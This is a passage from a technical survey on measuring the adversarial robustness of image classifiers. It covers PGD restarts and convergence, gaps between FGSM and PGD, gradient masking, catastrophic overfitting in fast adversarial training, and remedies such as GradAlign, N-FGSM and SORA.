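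If one random start succeeds on an image with probability p, then at least one of r independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. For p = 0.01, 20 starts give an 18% chance of success and 300 give 95%. Probabilities this low do occur. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 starts on single images and found some images where only a good starting point led to a high loss.

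Restarts need more care if the classifier's output is random, a problem that *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) discusses. Suppose such a classifier labels an unchanged image correctly 99% of the time. The chance that it labels the image correctly 20 times in a row is 82%, so counting the worst of 20 tries lowers the measured accuracy even if the attack does nothing. It is better to choose the most damaging image first and then estimate the accuracy on it with fresh random draws.

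PGD must also return the best point it visited. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point even when only an earlier point had fooled the classifier. In one evaluation they repeated, this happened on 33% of the images. Newer versions may differ, so an evaluator should check the code.

When choosing the best point found, the attack should prefer misclassified points to correctly classified ones, and only then compare their losses. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees an error, because some other label must then be more probable than the true one. A loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct label. Between these values the label could be right or wrong, so an attack that keeps only the point with the highest loss could discard a misclassified point with a loss of 1.0 in favour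 of a correctly classified one with a loss of 1.5. The attack should therefore check the predicted label at every step. It should also check the original image, so that images the classifier already gets wrong count as errors.

### Adding steps and restarts until the result levels off

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. It reports that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of one brightness level generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although attacks on a few defences have needed a million. Stopping early can also distort a comparison between two classifiers. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and another with no weight decay. After five steps of PGD, their accuracies were 7.11%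 and 0.12%, which made the penalty look useful. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy was also below 0.1%.

Pintor and colleagues give a test of convergence for a single image. Let $B_t$ be the highest loss found in the first t steps. For an attack that raises the loss, their measure is

$$D = \frac{B_T - B_{T-10}}{B_T - B_0},$$

the share of the total increase that came in the last ten steps. If D is 1% or more, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. It flagged every image in the ten-step evaluation of the combined networks.

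A low D can also mean that the attack got stuck. The same researchers tested defensive distillation, an early defence that makes a network so confident that its gradients vanish. D was zero because the attack never moved. Robust accuracy was 95%, but it fell to 1% after they repaired the gradient.

The evaluator has to vary steps and restarts separately, because accuracy can level off as one increases but keep falling as the other does. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9%. This was measured on a subset of 1,000 images, so the standard error is about 1.6 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

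In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) ran both checks on a network trained partly on adversarial examples from earlier epochs. Going from 40 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, and going from one start to 20 lowered it to 51.82%. They concluded that their method does not obfuscate gradients. This is good evidence that PGD had converged, but not that it had found every adversarial example. In their main comparison, a network trained the same way had 52.97% accuracy under PGD with five restarts and 49.79% under AutoAttack. A 3-point difference is not alarming, but it shows that PGD missed some adversarial examples. Planting adversarial examples at known places in the classifier is a more direct test of whether an attack can find them.

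### Comparing the outcomes image by image

The evaluator should save each attack's result for every image, because the two accuracies alone don't show how often the attacks agree.

| | PGD fails | PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **FGSM fails** | 57 | 13 |
| **FGSM succeeds** | 2 | 128 |

The classifier is right on 70 images under FGSM and on 59 under PGD, so its accuracies are 35% and 29.5% and the gap is 5.5 points. (These are the accuracies in Gomes's table for the network trained on PGD examples at 8/255, but the four counts are made up.)

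To find the uncertainty, give each image a score of +1 if only PGD succeeds, −1 if only FGSM succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average score. With b images of the first kind and c of the second, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{15-\frac{121}{200}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. A 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 9.2 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 4.7 points, and the gap would look like noise. The paired figure is smaller because the 185 images on which the attacks agree add nothing to the difference. If the share of disagreements stays the same, reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 720 images.

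This error covers only the choice of images. A different random seed for PGD, or a second network trained the same way, could change the gap by more.

The two images that only FGSM fooled are worth examining separately, whatever the statistics, because in each case PGD definitely missed an adversarial example that a single step found. The evaluator can rerun PGD on just these images with other step sizes and more starts. If it then succeeds, the original settings were too weak, and the whole test set needs the stronger ones. If it still fails, the loss around these images probably has misleading peaks.

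### Why there is no universal threshold

No fixed number of points separates a normal gap from a suspicious one. Gomes tested 11 published defences at 8/255. He saw no sign of masking in nine, whose gaps ranged from 0 to 7.5 points. The other two lost roughly 30 points more to AutoAttack than to PGD, yet their gaps were 2.5 and 4 points. A threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most of the other nine.

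The gap also varies with the architecture, the data and the budget, so the most useful comparison is with a sound reference model. This is a network of the same architecture that the evaluator has trained with PGD on the same data, and whose accuracy falls little further under AutoAttack. If the reference has a gap of 5 points and the classifier under test has a gap of 25, the difference needs an explanation. If both gaps are near 5, the result is not unusual, but masking is still possible.

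### Measures that help explain a gap

A few measurements that take less compute can indicate why a gap is large, or raise suspicion when it is small. Gomes proposed several and recommends two.

His first recommendation is the cosine of the angle between the FGSM perturbation $\delta_F$ and the PGD perturbation $\delta_P$, averaged over images:

$$\cos(\delta_F,\delta_P) = \frac{\delta_F\cdot\delta_P}{\|\delta_F\|_2\,\|\delta_P\|_2}.$$

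If both attacks move every pixel by the full budget, the cosine similarity between their perturbations is 1 − 2f, where f is the share of pixels they move in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.72 then means that they move 14% of the pixels in opposite directions. A cosine near zero means that they do so for about half the pixels, as two random perturbations would.

The other measure is the average cosine between successive perturbations of PGD, which is high if the attack keeps moving in the same direction. Gomes's description could mean either the total change so far or the individual steps. His low values only make sense for individual steps, because the total changes after one and two steps have a cosine of about 0.71 even when the steps are unrelated.

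He also measured the linearisation error. It compares the network's raw score l for its predicted class with the straight-line prediction of that score:

$$\frac{\big|\,l(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla l(x)-l(x+\delta)\,\big|}{|\,l(x+\delta)\,|}.$$

His results at 8/255 include a network trained with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels.

| Training | FGSM–PGD cosine | Successive PGD cosine | Linearisation error | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
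|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.719 | 0.586 | 0.43 | 27.5 |
| FGSM at 8/255, no collapse | 0.696 | 0.558 | 0.30 | 26.0 |
| FGSM at 8/255, after collapse | 0.067 | 0.064 | 3.37 | 0.0 |
| Undefended, 100 epochs | 0.064 | 0.038 | 3.85 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.674 | 0.570 | 0.49 | 10.0 |

These measures are almost the same for the collapsed network and the undefended one, so, like the gap, they can't show whether a defence caused the problem. They also don't measure robustness, since the network with Jacobian regularisation has values close to those of the PGD-trained one but is much less robust.

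The cosine did help with the two published defences whose gaps looked normal, which had values of 0.45 and 0.48, while the other nine ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. But a high cosine can be misleading too, because it ignores distance. It is 1 on both curve A, where only FGSM fails, and curve C, where both attacks fail. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so they need a reference model just as the gap does. The linearisation error also divides by a score that may be close to zero, which may be why its average for the collapsed network jumps from 3.4 at 8/255 to 148.5 at 16/255.

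The Slope measure, which Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope*, proposed, compares the predicted rise in the loss with the actual rise after one step of size η:

$$S(x)=\frac{\eta\,\|g\|_1}{L(x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g))-L(x)},$$

where g is the gradient at x and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. A value of 1 means that the prediction was exact. Between 0 and 1, the loss rose more than predicted. A negative value means that the step lowered the loss, and the researchers report zero where the gradient has vanished. In their examples, S was 1.188 for an adversarially trained network, 0.260 for an undefended one and −0.002 for a defence with very noisy gradients. For defensive distillation it was 0.000 with the usual loss and 1.003 with the raw scores, which shows that the loss was at fault.

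They treat any S of 1 or more as good, but a large value means the loss hardly rose. S also depends on the step size η. On curve A, the slope at 0 is 6. With η = 0.3, the predicted and actual rises are both 1.8, so S = 1. With η = 0.9, the loss rises by only 0.17 instead of the predicted 5.4, and S is about 32. With η = 1, the loss falls by 0.1, and S = −60. Their ℓ∞ experiments used steps of 0.001 to 0.01, at most a third of an 8/255 budget. A small η tests the kind of step PGD takes. To explain why FGSM failed, the evaluator should set η = ε. Because S is so unstable when the actual rise is near zero, it is safer to look at the two rises than at an average of their ratio.

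The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, applies to the point $x^k$ where PGD stopped. Wang and colleagues define it as the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient at that point predicts anywhere in the box around the original image $x^0$:

$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(x-x^k)\cdot\nabla_x L(x^k)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1-(x^k-x^0)\cdot\nabla_x L(x^k).$$

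FOSC is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient is zero or if every pixel with a nonzero slope is already at the edge of the box in the direction that raises the loss. The formula leaves out the valid pixel range, so if darkening an already black pixel would raise the loss, FOSC stays above zero even when PGD can do nothing more.

Wang and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. The groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, so low FOSC was a good sign of a strong attack on that network. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used sudden rises in FOSC to detect masking during training. But a low value shows only that PGD has no slope left to follow. If curve B had a smooth peak at 0.1, PGD could stop there with a FOSC of zero and a loss of 0.4, and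 miss the loss of 2.0 at the edge of the box.

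## Classifiers that resist only one-step attacks

The two largest gaps in Gomes's measurements, 73 and 77 points, are for networks trained on FGSM examples. Such networks resist the attack used in their training but almost nothing stronger, because a network can satisfy the training objective without becoming robust.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Training on FGSM examples replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with the loss at a single point:

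$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big].$$

The weights θ appear twice in this expression. They determine how the network classifies the perturbed image, and through the gradient they also determine which perturbed image it receives. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can therefore reach a low training loss in two very different ways. In one, no image in the box has a high loss, so the network is robust:

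$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x') \approx 0.$$

In the other, which they call a degenerate minimum, the loss is low at the FGSM point and high elsewhere in the box. The one-pixel curve A has this shape, so training on its FGSM point would correct almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

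In PGD training, the loss also depends on θ both directly and through the adversarial examples. But PGD uses a series of gradients computed at different points, and it is harder for training to make that series unreliable than to make a single gradient unreliable.

### Label leaking

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues noticed a symptom of this problem in ImageNet networks they had trained on FGSM examples. Some networks were more accurate on the adversarial images than on the unchanged ones, an effect the researchers called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Because the perturbation is also a simple, predictable function of the image, a network can learn to recover the label from it.

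Teymourian and colleagues trained a more recent network, a WideResNet-28, on CIFAR-10 with a randomised version of FGSM and a budget of 8/255. On average, it classified 84.1% of unchanged test images correctly and 92.1% of those perturbed by FGSM, so at least 8% of the images were classified correctly only after the perturbation. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.06%.

Kurakin and colleagues advised against using the true label in one-step attacks, in either training or evaluation. An evaluator can instead use the network's predicted label, or target the least likely label as Step-LL does. Either choice keeps the attack from revealing the true label, so one-step accuracy should no longer exceed clean accuracy by much. The degenerate minimum remains, however, because the network can still learn to make its gradient at the image a poor guide for the attack.

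### The ImageNet measurements

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network trained on Step-LL examples, so the attack had not revealed the true labels to it. The perturbation budget was 16/256. They also trained a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way and compared both with undefended networks of the same design.

They suspected that the loss was bent sharply just around each image, so they designed a one-step attack that first moves away from it. R+FGSM takes a random step of size α and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

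$$x' = x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r),\quad r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)\big).$$

This is the random-FGSM that Lee and Chandrakasan later tested. R+Step-LL is the same attack aimed at the least likely label. Tramèr and colleagues set α to ε/2 and compared R+Step-LL with plain Step-LL and with an attack that takes two gradient steps. The table gives each attack's error rate, in percent, on 10,000 test images.

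| Network | No attack | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

Step-LL raises the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 by less than 5 percentage points. Adding a random step before the gradient step raises the error to 64.8%, even though the gradient step is then only half as long.

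On a loss without curvature, the random step would make the attack weaker. For the two-class linear classifier, a random sign pattern changes the margin by zero on average, and the gradient step that follows lowers it by (ε − α)‖w‖₁, which is half of FGSM's reduction when α = ε/2. So when R+Step-LL does better than Step-LL, the gradient after the random step must give a much better attack direction than the gradient at the image. R+Step-LL also did better on the undefended networks, but there the random step added only 6 to 10 points of error, compared with 38 for the adversarially trained Inception v3.

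The comparison with two gradient steps is even more telling. That attack and the random step followed by a gradient step both end with a gradient step of ε/2, and they differ only in how they choose the first half of the perturbation. Starting with a random step fooled the trained Inception v3 more often, by 6.5 points, while sampling error with 10,000 images is well under one point. The gradient at the image was therefore less useful than a random direction. Two gradient steps worked better against the trained Inception ResNet v2, so its gradient at the image was poor but still more useful than a random direction.

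The gap alone would have been a weak clue here. Step-LL accuracy exceeds two-step accuracy by 31.7 points for the trained Inception v3 and by 16.7 for the undefended one. For Inception ResNet v2, the gaps are nearly equal, at 20.2 and 19.2 points. In both networks, however, training raised one-step accuracy almost to the level of clean accuracy.

Other measurements suggest that the trained networks' gradients point in the wrong direction. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterated perturbations was 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 for the trained one. The trained network's gradient was longer on average, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so it had not vanished.

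Tramèr and colleagues also took 500 correctly classified images and looked for adversarial directions that roughly follow the gradient. On the trained Inception v3, with budgets of 10/256 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the other images they found at least 90 such directions, all at right angles to each other, so training had not removed the adversarial examples near these images.

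### Attacks computed on other networks

A transfer attack is computed on one network and applied to another, so it does not use the target's gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, Step-LL examples from four other networks caused 35.2% to 36.3% error, compared with 26.6% for examples computed on the network itself. On the undefended Inception v3, the network's own examples caused 69.6% error and the best transferred ones 43.8%. On the trained network, as on Papernot and colleagues' digit classifier, the attack with less information about the target did better, which is a sign of gradient masking.

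Training weakened the Step-LL attack itself, as shown by transferring examples from the trained network to another one. Examples computed on the trained Inception v3 caused 31.1% error on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the undefended Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to classify ordinary Step-LL examples, the examples computed on it would still fool other networks about as often.

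Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which the adversarial examples in each batch come either from the network being trained or from one of several fixed, pre-trained networks. The weights of the network being trained can't influence the examples from the fixed networks. For Inception v3, this lowered the highest error rate across a set of transfer attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%. Two gradient steps were again a more effective attack than a random step followed by one gradient step.

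Yet the white-box error under R+Step-LL and iterated attacks stayed about as high as before. The method reduced the masking but did not make the network robust to an attacker who has its weights. In a 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues add that a newer transfer attack cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22% at 16/255.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The ImageNet experiments compared finished networks, while *Fast is better than free* (2020), by Wong, Rice and Kolter, described catastrophic overfitting during training. PGD accuracy often collapses within a single epoch, and tracking clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse because clean accuracy doesn't fall.

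Teymourian and colleagues describe how the loss changes shape in three stages. Early in training, the loss along the FGSM direction is nearly linear. A few updates before the collapse, the decision boundary begins to wrap around both the original image and its FGSM example, leaving a curved region between them that the network still classifies correctly. The curvature then grows until the network misclassifies that region.

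The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for a collapsed network and for one trained with ten-step PGD.

| Attack budget | Collapsed, FGSM | Collapsed, PGD | PGD-trained, FGSM | PGD-trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| 5/255 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| 9/255 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
| 13/255 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| 17/255 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

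The PGD-trained network's FGSM accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, while the collapsed network's accuracy rises from 38% to 91% when the budget increases from 3/255 to 5/255. Running FGSM at several small budgets is therefore a quick test for this kind of collapse, and it needs no iterated attack. Teymourian and colleagues call the pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted particular perturbation sizes. When they trained with larger budgets, the peak in FGSM accuracy moved to larger perturbations.

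Their explanation is that training with a fixed, large step always tests the loss at the same distance from the image, so it lowers the loss there and leaves shorter distances unchecked. The distortion can then reinforce itself, because as the loss curves, more FGSM examples have a lower loss than the original image, and training on them makes the distortion worse. In plots of the loss along the FGSM direction, collapsed networks on three datasets all had a bump close to the image followed by a flat region. Undefended networks also had distorted losses, but without a consistent shape.

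Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. A backdoor is a hidden rule, usually planted through poisoned training data, that makes a network give a chosen label to any input containing a certain trigger. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class, and that the network learns to respond to it through a separate set of internal features. This account resembles label leaking, but it also suggests where in the network the leak takes effect.

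To test it, they kept a running average of the perturbation direction for each class and added a loss term that pushes perturbations away from their class average. A ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 ended with 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD without the term and 34.0% with it. The network trained with the term had 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The result fits their account but isn't strong evidence for it, because many other added terms also prevent the collapse. One of their own measurements also seems to count against it. If a shared trigger marked each class, one might expect perturbations within a class to be more alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, but they were less alike. The network's predictions on those perturbed images were more uniform, which fits the account better. Teymourian and colleagues' account explains the jump in accuracy between 3/255 and 5/255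 more directly. Both accounts could be right, since one concerns the shape of the loss and the other the features that produce it.

### Using the gap as a monitor during training

Wong, Rice and Kolter found that running PGD on a small batch of training images is enough to detect the collapse. At regular intervals, the developer measures accuracy under FGSM and PGD on the batch and saves the weights. If PGD accuracy drops sharply while FGSM accuracy holds or rises, the developer stops training and restores the last weights saved before the drop.

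The test adds little computation. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of 128 images, and FGSM training computes two gradients per batch, or 782 in all. Running ten steps of PGD on one batch adds ten more, about 1.3%. At 45% accuracy, a batch of 128 gives a standard error of roughly 4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to zero but not a slow decline. The collapse can happen within an epoch, so testing several times per epoch reduces the amount of training lost.

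PertAlign, the cosine in Teymourian and colleagues' curvature formula, reacts sooner. Training already computes both gradients, so measuring it adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at around batch 3,775, and the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated at around batch 3,825. Those fifty or so updates are enough time to lower the step size or switch to a stronger training attack.

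Stopping training before it collapses preserves a robust network, but usually a mediocre one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, the best weights from a run that later collapsed had 54.7% clean accuracy and 12.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding their penalty on unusual weights prevented the collapse, and the final network reached 74.8% and 15.7%. In the first run, the collapse came before the network had learned to classify ordinary images well.

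A weak PGD attack can also miss the failure. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained three networks with each of more than 20 methods. One method, ELLE, penalises departures from a linear loss. Its networks averaged 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. With only three runs, a spread this wide means that at least one network was far weaker than the others, and ten-step PGD did not reveal it. Developers should therefore run a longer attack, and AutoAttack if possible, on their final weights.

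### Random starts

Wong, Rice and Kolter's own remedy was to begin the training attack at a random point. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random change η for every pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + η.
3. Move each pixel by 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the total change to the range from −ε to ε, and train on the result.

Training a CIFAR-10 network with this method took six minutes, and the network was 45% accurate under PGD at 8/255. This was surprising because Tramèr and colleagues had already trained a network on R+FGSM examples of handwritten digits, and it was over 90% accurate under R+FGSM but only 18.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. The two methods are almost the same, so the step sizes must matter a great deal.

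One reason is that training tests the loss at varied and slightly smaller distances. For a pixel with a positive slope, the change before clipping lies between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. After clipping, 62.5% of such pixels are at ε and the rest are spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε, for an average change of 0.86ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the smaller size helps and that randomness is not important in itself. They also found that random starts do not prevent the collapse at larger budgets.

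Random starts are unreliable even at 8/255. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 trained with random starts had 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a WideResNet-28 had 0%. A ResNet-18 averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01, which is what three runs with accuracies of 42.45%, 0% and 0% would give. A published result from a single run could therefore come from a lucky seed.

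### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign tries to keep the loss straight. Since FGSM is optimal when the gradient is constant throughout the box, they penalise changes in its direction. At each update, the method computes the gradient at the image and at a random point in the box, and adds

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d,$$

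to the training loss. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* sums up the original gains over plain FGSM as more than 7 points of robust accuracy for random starts and more than 10 for GradAlign.

GradAlign is slow because its penalty contains gradients, which training has to differentiate again. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, nearly three times as long as training with random starts and not much less than the 7,027 seconds of PGD training.

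GradAlign's success also depends on the setting. When Zhao and colleagues tested it at 16/255, it collapsed in all three runs, although it was designed for larger perturbations. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, and accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed below 9% for every value.

### N-FGSM

*Make Some Noise* (De Jorge et al., 2022) uses larger random noise in a method called N-FGSM. The method draws each pixel's noise from −2ε to 2ε, computes the gradient at the noisy image, and adds a step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. It does not clip the total change to the range from −ε to ε. For a pixel with a positive gradient, the total change lies between −ε and 3ε and averages ε. A quarter of the pixels move against the gradient, and half move by more than ε in its direction.

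The training images can therefore lie outside the box on which the evaluator will test the network, but the evaluation is still valid as long as the test attack stays within the budget. The varied distances make it hard for the network to fit a single perturbation size. The method requires no more gradient computations than plain FGSM training.

N-FGSM has been more reliable than random starts alone. Teymourian and colleagues report about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack for two ResNet-18 variants on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with little variation between runs. But with the same settings, its accuracy on PathMNIST was only 1.9%. Halving the step size raised accuracy on PathMNIST to 37.1% under ten-step PGD but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. Searching for the right step size on each new dataset takes up some of the time that one-step training saves.

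### Adapting the step to the curvature

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, changes the step size during training. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and p its sign. A second-order approximation of the loss along p is

$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp,$$

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss curves downwards, so that $p^{\top}Hp$ is negative, the approximation has its maximum at $\alpha^*=-\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$. Computing H would take too long, but the gradient g′ after a step of size α gives an estimate, since $p^{\top}g'\approx\|g\|_1+\alpha\,p^{\top}Hp$. Substituting this gives

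$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

If the slope along p has halved after the step, the best step is twice as long as the one taken. If the slope has the same size but the opposite sign, the best step is half as long. If the slope has grown, the formula no longer gives a maximum, and SORA uses its largest allowed step, 2ε.

In practice, SORA averages the slope ratio over recent batches, so it needs no extra gradients. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*.

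On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the largest step, and its results were about the same as N-FGSM's. Adapting the step size mattered on PathMNIST, where SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without the computed step size, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

Teymourian and colleagues stress that they used the same settings on every dataset, while other methods need tuning. That is an advantage, but they chose two of those settings, including the constant 0.02, using PathMNIST. Changing that constant to 0.05 gave a PGD accuracy of only 19.9% on PathMNIST. Their results on ImageNet-100, which they did not use for tuning, are better evidence. On that dataset, SORA had 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM had 15.5%, a much smaller lead.

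### Which remedies hold up under AutoAttack

The table gives Teymourian and colleagues' AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255, in percent, averaged over runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with random starts | 42.5 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 42.5 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 20.7 |
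| N-FGSM | 44.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| SORA | 43.8 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.2 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 22.9 |

At this budget, GradAlign, N-FGSM and SORA all prevent the collapse on CIFAR images, and N-FGSM and SORA come within about 2.5 points of PGD training. The PreActResNet-18 trained with N-FGSM had 53.3% accuracy under FGSM and 48.7% under PGD, which looks like an ordinary gap.

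Pan and Yao found an even smaller gap between one-step and PGD training. They trained every method for 100 epochs with the same architecture and settings. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a one-step method called LIET reached 50.0% in little more than a third of the time. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, but these accuracies are in the usual range for 8/255. LIET removes label information during training, so its success is consistent with the label-leaking explanation. But Pan and Yao are among LIET's inventors, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

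All the networks in the benchmark used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. Without it, PGD training reached only 44.3%, so averaging made more difference than the choice between most of the methods. Pan and Yao also kept the weights with the best ten-step PGD accuracy on separate validation images, which amounts to early stopping. This is why plain FGSM training shows 37.3% under AutoAttack instead of zero. The benchmark measures the best network each method can produce, so a method that collapses late in training can still do well.

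The methods work much less well at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues report these percentage accuracies for a ResNet-18 at the end of training on CIFAR-10. "Stored starts" means FGSM-MEP, which begins each attack from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs and penalises changes in the prediction.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
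| Random starts | 80.8 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 70.9 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ZeroGrad (ignores the smallest slopes) | 75.6 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 16.8 | 10.9 |
| Random starts and weight penalty | 74.8 | 46.8 | 36.2 | 22.7 | 15.7 |
| Stored starts | 82.4 | 71.2 | 13.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Stored starts and weight penalty | 65.3 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 32.7 | 22.2 |

Zhao and colleagues proposed the weight penalty after noticing that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average size in their layer. The penalty grows exponentially with that distance and has little effect until a weight is about ten average sizes away. Ordinary penalties on large weights did not prevent the collapse. In their comparison, an earlier method that makes the network treat clean and perturbed images alike had the highest final accuracy under AutoAttack, at 22.4%.

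Ten steps of PGD are far too few at this budget. For the network with random starts and the weight penalty, the gap is 10.6 points with ten steps and 24.1 with 50, and AutoAttack lowers accuracy by another 7 points. The network with stored starts had collapsed completely, but its accuracy under ten-step PGD was still 13.1%. Accuracies measured with ten-step PGD at 16/255 are therefore probably well above what AutoAttack would give. Examples are the 29.2% for N-FGSM and 27.1% for SORA that Teymourian and colleagues report.

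### FGSM in fine-tuning

Plain FGSM training is much safer when the network starts out robust. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* takes transformers that were adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes them on new datasets with FGSM. Updating all the weights of a Swin transformer caused no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Problems began at 12/255, and at 16/255 the network's peak robust accuracy was 10 points below that of PGD fine-tuning.

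Updating fewer weights made the training more stable. It stayed stable up to 12/255 when it updated only small added layers (adapters), up to 16/255 when it updated only the bias terms, and up to 32/255 when it updated only the final classification layer. According to the paper, these limits leave the network less freedom to reach the degenerate minimum. If only the last layer can change, training can't create new curvature in the layers below it.

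AutoAttack evaluations support the result at the two usual budgets. Averaged over four ways of fine-tuning, AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 on a dataset of dog breeds was 25.9% after FGSM training and 26.4% after PGD training. On flowers, the figures were 41.1% and 41.5%. At 4/255 the differences were no larger, and FGSM training took about a quarter of the time. Random starts and GradAlign did not improve ten-step PGD accuracy at 8/255. At larger budgets, the evidence for stability comes only from ten-step PGD, and stable training there does not mean the network is robust. At 32/255, robust accuracy was already low when the classification layer was trained with PGD, and about half as high when it was trained with FGSM.

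## Why iterated attacks get stuck and how to repair them

PGD sometimes misses adversarial examples that a single step finds, and sometimes both attacks miss them. The attack's settings may be wrong, the gradient may be wrong or missing, or a correct gradient may lead to a small peak in the loss. The repair depends on the cause.

### Testing the gradient

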